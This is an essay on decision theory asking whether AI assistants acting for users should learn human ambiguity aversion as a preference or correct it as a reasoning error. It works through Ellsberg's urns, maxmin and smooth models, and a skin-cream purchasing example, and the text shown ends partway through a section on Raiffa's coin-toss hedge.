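# Should AI assistants learn human ambiguity aversion as a value or correct it as an error?

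## What ambiguity aversion is and why an assistant cannot ignore it

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds, in a pattern that no single assignment of probabilities can explain. It became a distinct subject when Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described simple choices in which many reasonable people deliberately behave this way. Economists and psychologists have since developed many theories and run many experiments based on those choices.

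An AI assistant that buys, books or recommends things for a user has to work out what the user wants, and much of its evidence is the user's past choices. If the user tends to avoid unknown odds, those choices will reflect this ambiguity aversion. The assistant will then reproduce the aversion when it acts for the user, remove it, or try to find out the reasons for it. What it should do depends largely on whether the aversion is something the user values or an error in the user's reasoning, which decision theorists have debated for over sixty years.

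In this literature, *risk* means uncertainty with known probabilities, as with a fair coin or a roulette wheel. *Ambiguity* means uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Ellsberg thought ambiguity depended on the amount, type, and reliability of a person's information, and on how far the different pieces agree. A large body of evidence can therefore leave a lot of ambiguity if the studies contradict each other. His examples included the results of research and development and the performance of a new President.

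In "ambiguity aversion", ambiguity refers to odds that aren't well known. People who work with language models often use "ambiguous" differently, to describe a request whose meaning is unclear. A user can clearly ask for whichever treatment is most likely to work, and the odds will still be ambiguous if nobody has measured the success rates properly.

### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, so there may be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a player can bet on its colour.

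| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The player chooses between red and black, and then, with the same urn, between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. A very frequent pattern, Ellsberg reported, is to take red in the one case and black-or-yellow in the other. The attraction is easy to see. Red wins with a chance of exactly 1/3. Black-or-yellow wins with a chance of exactly 2/3, because the unknown number of black balls and the unknown number of yellow balls add up to a known 60. The chance on black alone could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance on red-or-yellow anything from 1/3 to 1. (Some people go the other way both times, and so seek ambiguity. Others are indifferent.)

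If the player assigns a probability to each colour, preferring red to black means thinking a red ball is more likely than a black one. But preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means thinking a black ball is more likely than a red one, since yellow pays the same in both bets, and this contradicts the first belief.

The theory in trouble here is subjective expected utility, which the statistician Leonard Savage derived from a set of axioms in 1954. According to this theory, a rational person gives each event one probability, gives each outcome a utility (a number for how good it is), and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a handbook survey of the field, write the value of an option that yields outcome $x_j$ if event $E_j$ happens as

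$$W = \sum_{j} U(x_j)\,\mu(E_j)$$

where $U$ is the utility and $\mu$ the person's own probability. Set the utility of $100 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0, and write $r$, $b$ and $y$ for the probabilities of the three colours. The red bet is then worth $r$ and the black bet $b$, so choosing red requires $r > b$. The other choice requires $b + y > r + y$. Take $y$ off both sides and what remains is $b > r$.

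Changing the stakes doesn't remove the contradiction. Each bet has only two possible outcomes, so any other utilities for the two sums multiply both comparisons by the same positive number. Ordinary risk aversion, the reluctance to stake a sure $50 on an even chance of $100, therefore cannot explain the pattern, and even a very risk-averse person can satisfy Savage's theory.

The Savage axiom that these choices break is the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on events in which both give the same result. In the urn, that event is drawing a yellow ball, since red and black both pay nothing on yellow, and red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow both pay $100. Without the yellow column in the table, the two choices are identical, so a player who picks red over black should also pick red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow.

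The reasoning behind the principle is hard to fault at first sight. If the player learned that the ball was not yellow, the choice would be between red and black, and the player prefers red. If the player learned that it was yellow, the two bets would pay the same. Either way the player has no reason to choose black, so not knowing whether the ball is yellow shouldn't be a reason either. Savage thought that almost no other principle of decision was so readily accepted. From here on, an *Ellsberg choice* means a choice of the known-odds bet that conflicts with subjective expected utility in a problem of this kind.

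### The maxmin rule

If people who make Ellsberg choices are not weighing outcomes by one set of probabilities, they might be doing something else just as orderly. The best-known candidate is the maxmin rule, to which Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989. Their idea is that the player has too little information to settle on one assignment of probabilities, and so keeps a whole set of them in play. Being averse to uncertainty, the player then judges each bet by its lowest expected utility anywhere in the set:

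$$W = \min_{\mu \in C} \sum_{j} U(x_j)\,\mu(E_j)$$

Here $C$ is the set of probability assignments the person regards as plausible. If $C$ has only one member, the rule reduces to subjective expected utility.

Machina and Siniscalchi apply this rule to the urn, letting $C$ contain every mix of black and yellow. The red bet is worth 1/3 whatever the mix. The black bet is worth 0, because its worst case is an urn with no black balls. Red-or-yellow is worth 1/3, because its worst case is an urn with 60 black balls and no yellow. Black-or-yellow is worth 2/3 under every mix. So red beats black, black-or-yellow beats red-or-yellow, and the rule permits the pair of choices that Savage's theory forbids. No single probability of drawing black could produce these values, because the rule values the black bet as if the urn had no black balls and the red-or-yellow bet as if it had 60.

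A set that wide gives strange results elsewhere. A bet on red-or-yellow is then worth no more than a bet on red alone, even though it also pays on yellow. A narrower set also produces the Ellsberg pattern. Suppose the player thinks there are between 20 and 40 black balls. The lowest chances of winning are then 30 in 90 for red, 20 in 90 for black, 50 in 90 for red-or-yellow and 60 in 90 for black-or-yellow, so the player still chooses red over black and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow.

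The rule also differs from fearing the worst outcome. Every bet in the table pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, so a player who looked only at those outcomes would be indifferent among them, as Ellsberg pointed out. The bets differ in how bad their odds might be.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when the person chooses as if by the maxmin rule, with some utility function and some set of probabilities. Most of the axioms are familiar from the standard theory, such as the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. One weakens the usual independence requirement so that it covers only mixtures with a prize that doesn't depend on the uncertain event. Another, which they call uncertainty aversion, requires that if a person is indifferent between two bets, a known-odds lottery between the two is at least as good as either. (The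 statistician Howard Raiffa had already used a coin toss of this sort to argue against Ellsberg.) The theorem shows that maxmin choosers are consistent by a clear standard, but it can't settle whether that standard is a good one.

Ellsberg proposed a milder rule. The person forms a best estimate of the probabilities, then takes a weighted average of the expected utility under that estimate and the lowest expected utility over the plausible set. The more the person trusts the estimate, the more weight it gets. Ellsberg was describing people who don't expect the worst, but who act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimate suggests. Machina and Siniscalchi note that this rule is in effect a special case of maxmin with a smaller set of probabilities.

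### Two creams

Bets on urns isolate the effect of ambiguity, but they aren't what people need assistants for. The rest of the discussion uses a more ordinary case.

A user with a minor itchy rash asks an assistant to choose between two creams and order one. The older cream has been around for decades, and large trials agree that it works for 49 percent of people. The newer cream has been tested only in a few small studies, which conflict. The best estimate is that it works for 55 percent, with a plausible range of 35 to 75. The creams have the same price and side effects, and the user cares only about whether the rash clears up.

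The assistant should order the newer cream if it maximizes expected utility, since 55 percent is more than 49 percent. It should order the older one if it follows the maxmin rule, since the newer cream might work for as few as 35 percent of people. Ellsberg's averaging rule can favor either cream, depending on the weight $\rho$ given to the best estimate. The newer cream scores $0.55\rho + 0.35(1-\rho)$, which is below the older cream's 0.49 whenever $\rho$ is under 0.7. A user who trusts the estimate fairly well, but not very well, would therefore still pick the older cream.

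The example uses close numbers so that the two rules disagree. If the newer cream had a plausible range of 50 to 60 percent, the rules would agree and the user's attitude to ambiguity would not affect the order. The example also uses a minor complaint, because a life-threatening illness would bring in other reasons for caution.

A user who picks the older cream may simply believe that the newer one works less than 49 percent of the time. That choice would fit subjective expected utility, so it is not, on its own, an Ellsberg choice. Showing ambiguity aversion takes a second choice. Suppose a friend offered the user $100 if a cream of the user's choosing failed on the next patient. A user who thought the newer cream worked less than 49 percent of the time would have to think it failed more than 51 percent of the time, and should bet on the newer cream to fail. A user who picks the older cream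 for the rash and also bets on it to fail is avoiding the unknown odds both times. Friends rarely offer bets like that, so an assistant that watches someone shop will usually see only the first choice.

### How a preference learner works

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from choices, ratings or statements, so that a system can act on it. One well-studied form is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the goals that would explain a person's actions. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual assumption, which is that the person acts optimally with respect to a cost function that the program doesn't know. The program then looks for the cost function that best fits what the person did. The appeal of learning goals instead of copying actions is that goals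 carry over to situations the person never faced.

A program can't infer what a person wants directly from their choices, though, because those choices also depend on what the person believes about the options and on any mistakes they make. So the designers have to supply a model of how wants, beliefs and mistakes lead to choices, and the program estimates the wants within that model. Ellsberg had seen part of this problem. Choices between gambles reflect both preferences for outcomes and expectations, and an observer can separate the two only if the choices obey Savage's axioms or something like them. When people's choices among gambles on certain events break the axioms, he concluded, an observer can't use those choices to recover either the probabilities people assign to the events or their utilities.

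A small calculation shows what goes wrong in the urn. Say the designers assume that the user maximises expected utility apart from random slips, and that slips become rarer as the gap between two options grows. A common way to write this makes the chance of picking the better of two options $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the gap in value on some scale. Whatever probabilities the program tries, if red beats black by $x$, then red-or-yellow beats black-or-yellow by the same $x$. The chance that the user makes both Ellsberg choices is therefore

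$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{x}}$$

and this is never more than 1/4, which it reaches at $x = 0$. The user could repeat the same two choices a hundred times in a row, and the best explanation open to the program would still be that the user was indifferent and choosing at random.

In the cream example, the error is harder to see and probably worse. Suppose the user buys the older cream every time, and the designers have programmed the assistant to assume that the user believes the published estimates and maximises expected utility. The program then can't attribute the choice to the user's beliefs, and the choice is too consistent to look like a slip, so the program can only adjust its estimate of what the user wants. It infers that the user likes the older cream for its own sake, at least enough to make up for a success rate six percentage points lower.

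Then a large trial shows that the newer cream works for 55 percent of people, as everyone had guessed. Now that the odds are known, a user who was avoiding ambiguity has no more reason to stay with the older cream and would switch at once. But the assistant keeps ordering the older cream because it wrongly learned that the user liked that cream for itself.

The designers could instead have classed every departure from expected utility as a mistake. The program would then infer that the user wants only clear skin, and the assistant would order the newer cream from the start, even though the user had perhaps been turning it down on purpose. The recorded purchases are the same in both cases. In general, once the designers have specified what the user believes, the program will treat any behavior that their model does not class as a mistake as evidence of what the user wants. Designers who leave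 ambiguity aversion out of the model therefore still decide how the assistant treats it, though not deliberately.

A model of a person's behaviour can include ambiguity aversion. Singh and colleagues replaced the expected-cost assumption with coherent risk measures, which judge an action by its worst expected cost over a set of probability distributions. This is the maxmin rule with costs in place of utilities, and their program learns the set from the person's behaviour. They tested it on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as they could without hitting it. From about a minute of driving per person, the program inferred driving styles ranging from highly cautious to risk-neutral. It predicted the drivers' behaviour better than a model that assumed risk neutrality, especially when a collision was possible.

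This is decent evidence that a learner does better when its model allows for caution. It is weaker evidence about ambiguity in particular, because the same measures cover aversion to both known and unknown risks, and a driver who hangs back may be averse to either. Also, the program aimed to predict and mimic drivers, so a better fit doesn't show whether a car that drives *for* one of these people should hang back in the same way. That depends on what the person would want from the car.

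### What the assistant might do

In the case of the rash, the assistant might learn the aversion as a value. On this view, the user dislikes unknown odds much as someone might dislike aisle seats, so the assistant should order the older cream. Plenty of theory fits this view. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, describe most of the economic literature on ambiguity as treating Ellsberg choices as rational and the attitude behind them as a matter of taste.

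Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who are critics of that literature, regard the choices in the urn as a mistake. An assistant that followed them would correct the aversion by ordering the newer cream, or at least by recommending it and explaining to the user why 55 is the number to use.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's account of where the mistake comes from also suggests a middle course between learning the aversion and correcting it. In much of life the person offering a bet can rig the odds, and it is then sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds. They argue that people carry this habit over to experiments in which nobody can rig anything. If they are right, the assistant should ask what the user is reacting to before it keeps or removes the aversion. The user may suspect that the maker of the newer cream paid for the studies, or may be happy to try it once better figures come in.

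Finally, the assistant could defer without deciding whether the aversion is rational. Deferring means acting for someone according to that person's own attitude to uncertainty, rather than the assistant's attitude or a fixed rule. The rash is the user's, so the assistant orders the cream the user would have ordered. In this example, learning the aversion as a value leads to the same purchase, but the two approaches could differ if someone showed conclusively that the aversion was an error. An assistant that had ordered the older cream because it considered the aversion a sound preference would have to change its order, while a deferring assistant could keep it.

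## The case for learning it as a value

The case for learning ambiguity aversion as a value starts from Ellsberg's claim that many careful people notice that their choices conflict with Savage's theory and still choose the same way. If people made Ellsberg choices only because they hadn't noticed the conflict, an assistant would have little reason to preserve those choices. Later theorists proposed different accounts of what people who stand by their choices might reasonably care about, and assistants built on those accounts would differ too.

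### Keeping the choice after seeing the axiom

Ellsberg wanted deliberate, orderly choices from people who had taken time to think and still did not wish to follow Savage's axioms. In the late 1950s he presented his urn problems to colleagues at seminars and in conversation, and let them reconsider their answers. Some, like the economist Paul Samuelson, chose as Savage's theory requires. Raiffa broke the axioms, felt guilty about it and went back to the analysis. But those who broke them also included the economist Jacob Marschak, Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation and Savage himself, according to Zappia (2016), in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions*.

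Savage's theory was about how people *should* choose, but he invited readers to test it against how they do choose. He offered his axioms as maxims that a reader would want to follow after reflection, and he had already applied this standard to himself. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais showed him some gambles with known odds, and Savage's answers broke his own axioms. He thought it over, reversed one of his preferences and concluded that he had corrected an error. He also accepted that a person who reflects and still holds a preference that conflicts with a principle must abandon or modify the principle.

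In his 1962 doctoral thesis, Ellsberg argued that the urns were a case of this kind. He admired Savage for letting readers refute the theory, and thought his urns had refuted it for some of them. Zappia recounts that Ellsberg accepted the axioms as "eminently reasonable" and denied only that they were "uniquely reasonable".

A defender of Savage might reply that people who break the axioms can accept, one by one, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, known as a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had shown that avoiding Dutch books requires betting prices that fit a single probability assignment. But he assumed that the most a person would pay for a bet is also the least that person would sell it for, and Ellsberg saw no good reason to assume this.

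Take the three-colour urn again, and a player who thinks it holds between 20 and 40 black balls. For a ticket that pays $100 on black, the player will pay up to $22 but won't sell for less than $45. The same goes for yellow. For red the prices are $33 and $34. No combination of trades at these prices guarantees a loss, because every one of them is favourable to the player if the urn happens to hold 30 black balls. So the player has no single probability for black and is still safe from a Dutch book. (This doesn't answer the separate charge that such a player will sometimes turn down free information.)

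Ellsberg's conversations are weak evidence because he asked colleagues, many of whom worked on decision theory, and some may have enjoyed being exceptions. The conversations do show that a person can understand the sure-thing principle as well as anyone and still not feel bound by it. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary people stand by their choices.

### Why thin evidence need not give one number

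People persist in plenty of mistakes, so persistence alone doesn't make a choice reasonable. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) defend ambiguity aversion by arguing that choosing a single probability with no information behind it means pretending to know something, and that this is itself irrational. Gilboa and Schmeidler had published axioms for the maxmin rule twenty years earlier.

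They illustrate it with a talk titled "Cydophines and Abordites". Before the talk, a listener has no idea what the words mean, or even whether they belong to chemistry or grammar. Savage's theory still requires the listener to act on some probability that all cydophines are abordites. Fifty percent seems just as neutral for the claim that all abordites are cydophines, or that nothing is both, but the three claims can't all get 50 percent without committing the listener to other odd beliefs. Nothing the listener knows favours one way of dividing up the possibilities over another.

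Savage's axioms also allow badly founded probabilities. A person who is certain that smoking is harmless, and who acts on this consistently, breaks none of them. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that rationality includes at least internal coherence, which the axioms capture, and beliefs that fit the evidence and that the person can justify. When there is little evidence, the two can conflict, and a person may reasonably give up some coherence to avoid making up a belief.

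Gilboa and colleagues' main example is a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but can itself cause deaths, and nobody knows either probability. Some babies will probably die whatever the official does, and a decision based on maximising expected utility with made-up probabilities would be hard to justify to the parents. The official could instead follow a default, such as the profession's common practice, or compare worst cases, as the maxmin rule does. Gilboa and colleagues admit that both have drawbacks. Defaults favour the status quo for no good reason, and maxmin violates the sure-thing principle, which they find very appealing. They think there may be no perfectly rational choice here.

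This makes the aversion permissible, but not necessarily correct. How far the argument helps the user with the rash depends on how well the evidence supports the 55 percent figure for the newer cream. Unlike cydophine, the cream has been tested in small studies, and someone derived the figure from them. If they combined the studies in a sensible way, using the figure is hardly making up a number. But if another sensible method would have given 45 percent, the argument applies with nearly full force.

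The argument also suits the creams better than it suits the three-colour urn in another way. Ellsberg described a second problem, with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they have to pick. This conflicts with subjective expected utility, because red and black in the unknown urn can't both have a probability below one half.

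Ambiguity aversion also breaks the sure-thing principle. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet on black from the known urn to a bet on red from the unknown urn. Both bets win if the known urn would give black and the unknown urn red, and both lose if the colours are the other way round. The principle says that swapping wins and losses in these two cases, where the bets have the same result, shouldn't change the preference. The swap turns the first bet into a bet on black from the unknown urn, and the second into a bet on red from the known urn. The person should therefore now prefer the unknown urn, but they still prefer the known one.

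Gilboa and colleagues point out that the player draws from only one urn, so never learns whether the colours would have differed. They find the principle less compelling when it relies on this artificial event than when it relies on drawing a yellow ball, which anyone can see. The creams are like the two urns, because the user puts on one and never finds out what the other would have done. It isn't obvious that an event must be observable to count in someone's reasoning, but if it must, the principle has less authority over most purchases than over the bet that made it famous.

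### Gilboa's test

If a choice can be permissible without being compulsory, an assistant needs a way to tell whether it is permissible for a particular user. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) separate two standards. Choosing one option over another is objectively rational if the chosen option has at least as high an expected utility under every probability assignment in the plausible set. It is subjectively rational if the chosen option does at least as well by the maxmin rule. With a range of 35 to 75 percent for the newer cream, neither cream is the objectively rational choice, and the older one is subjectively rational. With a range of 50 to 60 percent, the newer cream is the rational choice by both standards. In the keynote talk *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2026) describes a preference as objectively rational if its holder could convince any reasonable person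 that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody could convince its holder that it is wrong.

This second idea rests on a more general test from an earlier paper, *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa, 2014). Under this test, a way of behaving is irrational for a person if seeing an analysis of it makes them uneasy or embarrassed, and rational for them otherwise. The analysis can't bring in new facts, since anyone may regret a decision once the results are in, and it must be something the person could have worked out at the time.

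Gilboa contrasts framing effects, which are irrational by this test, with imperfect chess, which isn't. In framing effects, people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. He has taught many classes in which students did this, and none of them defended it. Pure logic determines what perfect chess is, and nobody plays it, but people feel no shame about this, and a lecture on the logic wouldn't improve their game.

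An assistant could try the test on the user with the rash. It would explain that no single estimate of how well the newer cream works fits both avoiding it and declining to bet that it will fail. If the user replies "oh, then get me the newer one," they have found an error, but if they reply "yes, I don't like guessing, either way," their aversion to ambiguity has passed the test.

Gilboa lists three features of the test that theorists may dislike. First, behaviour alone can't settle whether a person is rational, because someone has to find out how the person feels about it. Second, researchers would need surveys to establish what the axioms of rationality are, and the answers may vary by culture and by the stakes. Third, a person who is too slow to follow the explanation will feel no embarrassment and so will count as rational, while a quicker person who made the same choice will not. He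 defends the test as useful. If people are embarrassed when they see that they have broken a theory, it makes sense to teach them the theory. If they aren't, theorists should accept that the behaviour will persist.

He briefly mentions the difficulty that matters most for an assistant, which is that people can manipulate expressions of embarrassment. The assistant would both write the explanation and read the person's reaction to it, and a smug enough explanation could embarrass almost anyone into giving up almost any preference.

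Zappia (2018) argues in *Rationality under uncertainty* that Savage had already proposed this test and that Ellsberg had already used it against him. That seems right, and it means the reflective defence has changed little in sixty years. The defence can justify a user's aversion, but an assistant also needs a model to determine how strong the aversion is and what to do when the evidence changes.

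### Separating the ambiguity from the dislike of it

The maxmin rule has an awkward feature for a learner. A user whose set of success rates for the newer cream runs from 35 to 75 percent might have seen poor evidence, or might have seen decent evidence and be very cautious about it. The set has to represent both. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that keeps the two apart:

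$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(f)]\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the option and $u$ is the utility of its outcomes. Each $\pi$ is a probability assignment that might be true, such as one possible mix of balls in the urn. The person calculates the option's expected utility under each $\pi$. The function $\varphi$ then transforms each expected utility, always giving a higher output for a higher input. Finally, the person averages these outputs, weighting each by $\mu$, how likely they think that $\pi$ is to be true.

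Suppose a player thinks that the unknown urn holds either 25 or 75 red balls, with equal probability. Set the utility of winning at 1 and of losing at 0, and let $\varphi(x)=\sqrt{x}$. The known urn gives a 50 percent chance whatever the player believes, so a bet on it is worth $\sqrt{0.5}$, about 0.707. A bet on red from the unknown urn is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.25} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.683$$

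By symmetry, a bet on black from that urn is worth the same, so the player prefers the known urn for either colour. This happens because the square root flattens as it rises, so a drop in the chance of winning from 50 to 25 percent lowers the square root more than a rise from 50 to 75 percent increases it. If $\varphi$ were a straight line, the player would average 25 and 75, get 50, and be indifferent between the urns.

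To see how big the effect is, convert the value back into a known chance. A bet with a value of 0.683 is exactly as good to this player as a known chance of $0.683^2$, or about 46.7 percent. Economists call this the matching probability. It depends on both parts of the model:

| What the player thinks the unknown urn holds | $\varphi(x)=x$ | $\varphi(x)=\sqrt{x}$ | $\varphi(x)=-1/x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
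| 45 or 55 red balls | 50% | 49.9% | 49.5% |
| 25 or 75 red balls | 50% | 46.7% | 37.5% |

The player perceives more ambiguity further down each column and dislikes it more further right along each row. Klibanoff and colleagues treat ambiguity as a feature of the person's beliefs, represented by $\mu$, and the person's attitude to it as a feature of $\varphi$. As $\varphi$ bends more sharply, the matching probability falls towards the worst chance the player thinks possible, so the maxmin rule is the extreme case.

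Only $\varphi$, the dislike of not knowing, looks like a value, since no trial could show it to be false. Beliefs about a cream, by contrast, should change when a good trial comes out, and a user would usually want an assistant to act on better figures than their own.

The creams show why an assistant would want to know a user's attitude to ambiguity separately from the ambiguity itself. Suppose the newer cream works for either 35 or 75 percent of people, and the user thinks these equally likely, so the best estimate is 55 percent. For a user with $\varphi(x)=\sqrt{x}$, the newer cream is as good as one known to work for 53 percent. The older cream works for 49 percent, so the assistant should order the newer one even though the user is ambiguity averse. For a user with $\varphi(x)=-1/x$, the newer cream is only as good as a known 48 percent, so the assistant should order the older one. If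 new studies narrow the possibilities to 45 and 65 percent, the newer cream becomes as good as a known 53 percent for this second user, and the assistant should switch. It can do so without relearning anything about the user, unlike the assistant that mistook caution for a fondness for the older cream.

The separation does need $\mu$ to describe something definite. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave the smooth model new axioms and studied the case in which the person believes enough data would reveal the true probabilities. A cream's success rate fits this case well, but it is harder to say what data would reveal the true probability that a new President will do a good job.

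The argument that $\varphi$ is a value also has a gap. A player who thinks the urn is equally likely to hold 25 or 75 red balls could average the two cases and conclude that the chance of red is 50 percent. The curved $\varphi$ describes someone who doesn't do this, but the formula is the same whether the reason is a considered dislike of not knowing the odds or bad arithmetic.

### Caring about the chances themselves

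In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Bradley (2015) argues that a person can make Ellsberg choices while obeying all of Savage's axioms. In his view, the choices look inconsistent only because theorists have left something out of their description of what the person gets.

They leave out the chance of winning. People care about having a chance at something as well as getting it. Holding a losing lottery ticket isn't quite the same as never having had a ticket. If so, losing a bet on black from an urn with no black balls is worse than losing a bet on red, even though the money is the same, because the person who bet on black never had a chance.

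Bradley shrinks the urn to three balls, one red and two that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The bets then give these chances of winning $100:

| Bet | Other two both black | One black, one yellow | Both yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Let the player think the three mixes equally likely, and let $U$ be the utility of a *chance* of the money. Maximising expected utility, the player prefers red to black if $U(1/3)$ is greater than the average of $U(2/3)$, $U(1/3)$ and $U(0)$. The player prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow if $U(2/3)$ is greater than the average of $U(1/3)$, $U(2/3)$ and $U(1)$. Rearranged, the two conditions are

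$$U(\tfrac{1}{3})-U(0) \;>\; U(\tfrac{2}{3})-U(\tfrac{1}{3}) \;>\; U(1)-U(\tfrac{2}{3})$$

So chances of winning must have diminishing marginal utility, as money does for most people. Raising the chance from zero to one-third must be worth more than raising it from one-third to two-thirds, which must be worth more than raising it from two-thirds to one. The sure-thing principle still holds because the two bets no longer have the same outcome if the ball is yellow. If the urn had no black balls, for example, the red bettor has lost after having a one-third chance, and the black bettor has lost after having none.

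For a single prize, this is mathematically the smooth model with $U$ in place of $\varphi$, but Bradley interprets the curve differently. On his reading, Klibanoff and colleagues measure how good a chance is by its expected utility, and treat $\varphi$ as a distortion that comes from disliking a lack of information. Bradley thinks the curve itself measures how good the chance is, so it isn't a distortion.

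Bradley's view requires giving up part of the standard theory for known odds, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In their theory, a one-third chance of a prize is worth exactly a third as much as the prize. According to Bradley, theorists must give up this way of valuing chances, give up Savage's theory, or call Ellsberg choices irrational. He chooses the first. With one prize and known odds, this doesn't change behaviour, because people still prefer a bigger chance as long as a chance's value rises with its size. How quickly the value rises affects choices only when people are unsure what their chances are.

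#### Does the redescription prove too much?

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. These preferences look very inconsistent, but a defender can remove the cycle by saying that tea when the alternative was coffee is a different drink from tea when the alternative was juice. If this move is always available, no preferences can violate the axioms, so satisfying them is no achievement.

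Bradley replies that Savage's theory already requires outcomes to include everything that matters to the person, so if chances matter, leaving them out is a mistake in setting up the problem. This is a fair reply, but it needs evidence, apart from the Ellsberg choices themselves, that people care about chances in this way. It also matters whether any choices would still count as irrational under the theory once outcomes include chances.

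Some people who avoid ambiguity break Savage's axioms even after the redescription, so Bradley's defence doesn't cover them. Suppose one bet on the three-ball urn gives a 1/3 chance of winning whether the other two balls are both black or one of each colour. A second bet gives a 2/3 chance if they are both black and no chance if there is one of each. If they are both yellow, the two bets give the same chance. Bradley's player has to rank the bets the same way whatever that shared chance is. A maxmin player who considers every mix possible doesn't. If the shared chance is 1/3, this player prefers the first bet, because its worst chance is 1/3 and the second's is 0. If the shared chance is 0, both bets have a worst chance of 0, so they tie.

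The redescription also creates a technical problem. Savage's axioms apply to every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. If "won $100 on a one-third chance" is an outcome, the axioms apply to an option that yields it whichever ball is drawn. That option is impossible, because a bet that can't lose doesn't have a one-third chance of winning. The smaller table above avoids this problem by treating the chances themselves as the outcomes.

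Bradley looks for independent evidence in choices about losses. If people simply dislike missing information, they should avoid unknown odds of losing $100 just as they avoid unknown odds of winning it. He cites three experiments in which people avoided ambiguity about gains but sought it about losses, though he calls the data fairly sparse. These results count against a general dislike of missing information. They give only modest support to Bradley's own account, which lets people value chances of losses however they like and so would have fit the opposite result equally well.

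Bradley's other test comes from the economist Larry Epstein, who imagined bets on which mix the urn contains, with the mix decided by a draw from a second, partly unknown urn. Epstein expected people to avoid ambiguity here too, which the smooth model seems to rule out. Bradley expects them not to, because the player's choice doesn't affect the chances in the original urn. But the player is still choosing between known and unknown chances of a favourable draw from the second urn. Klibanoff and colleagues made much the same point in reply to Epstein. Bradley finds it unconvincing, but the point looks like a problem for him as well.

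### What the assistant would have to learn

An assistant built on the maxmin rule would learn a set of probabilities. If the user buys the older cream once, the assistant learns only that the user's set includes some success rate below 49 percent for the newer one. More purchases narrow this down. But since the set reflects both the evidence and the user's caution, the assistant has no principled way to shrink it when a new trial comes out, unless it also knows which part came from the evidence and which from the caution.

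With the smooth model, the assistant would learn a curvature parameter, which measures how sharply $\varphi$ bends. It has to know or assume what the user believed at the time of each choice, because different combinations of belief and curvature can lead to nearly the same choices. A user who thinks the unknown urn holds 37 or 63 red balls and has $\varphi(x)=-1/x$ has almost the same matching probability, 46.6 percent, as the user in the example with 25 or 75 and a square root. The assistant can then combine the learned parameter with current evidence. It might use a parameter learned from choices between skin creams to choose a hotel, if people have one attitude that covers both.

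Bradley's account gives less reason to expect that. A utility for chances is specific to a particular good, so the assistant would have to learn one for health and another for money, and probably separate ones for gains and losses. It would also have to take seriously what the user says about outcomes. If the user with the rash really cares only about whether it clears up, a chance of recovery that doesn't lead to recovery has no value to them, and on Bradley's account the assistant should order the newer cream.

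## The case for correcting it as an error

Defenders of ambiguity aversion mostly look at one decision at a time, and a person who makes Ellsberg choices in the urn problem suffers no identifiable loss. Critics therefore add something, such as a coin flip or new information, and try to show that the same person then does badly by their own standards. If the critics succeed, a user who understood the problem would want an assistant to correct the aversion, much as they would want it to correct their arithmetic.

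### Tossing a coin for the colour

Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that anyone who dislikes unknown odds can get rid of them by flipping a coin. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) illustrates his point clearly with a version of Ellsberg's two urns. The known urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red. The unknown urn holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in an undisclosed proportion. The player may bet on white, green or yellow.

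As in the original, choosing the known urn conflicts with subjective expected utility, since at least one of green and yellow must have a chance above 49 percent. But white is attractive because its odds are known.

The Raiffa hedge is to toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the unknown urn holds $g$ green balls, the chance of winning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{g}{100}+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{100-g}{100}=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

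The number of green balls cancels out. The player now has a known 50 percent chance, which is better than 49, so someone who wants known odds has no reason to bet on white.

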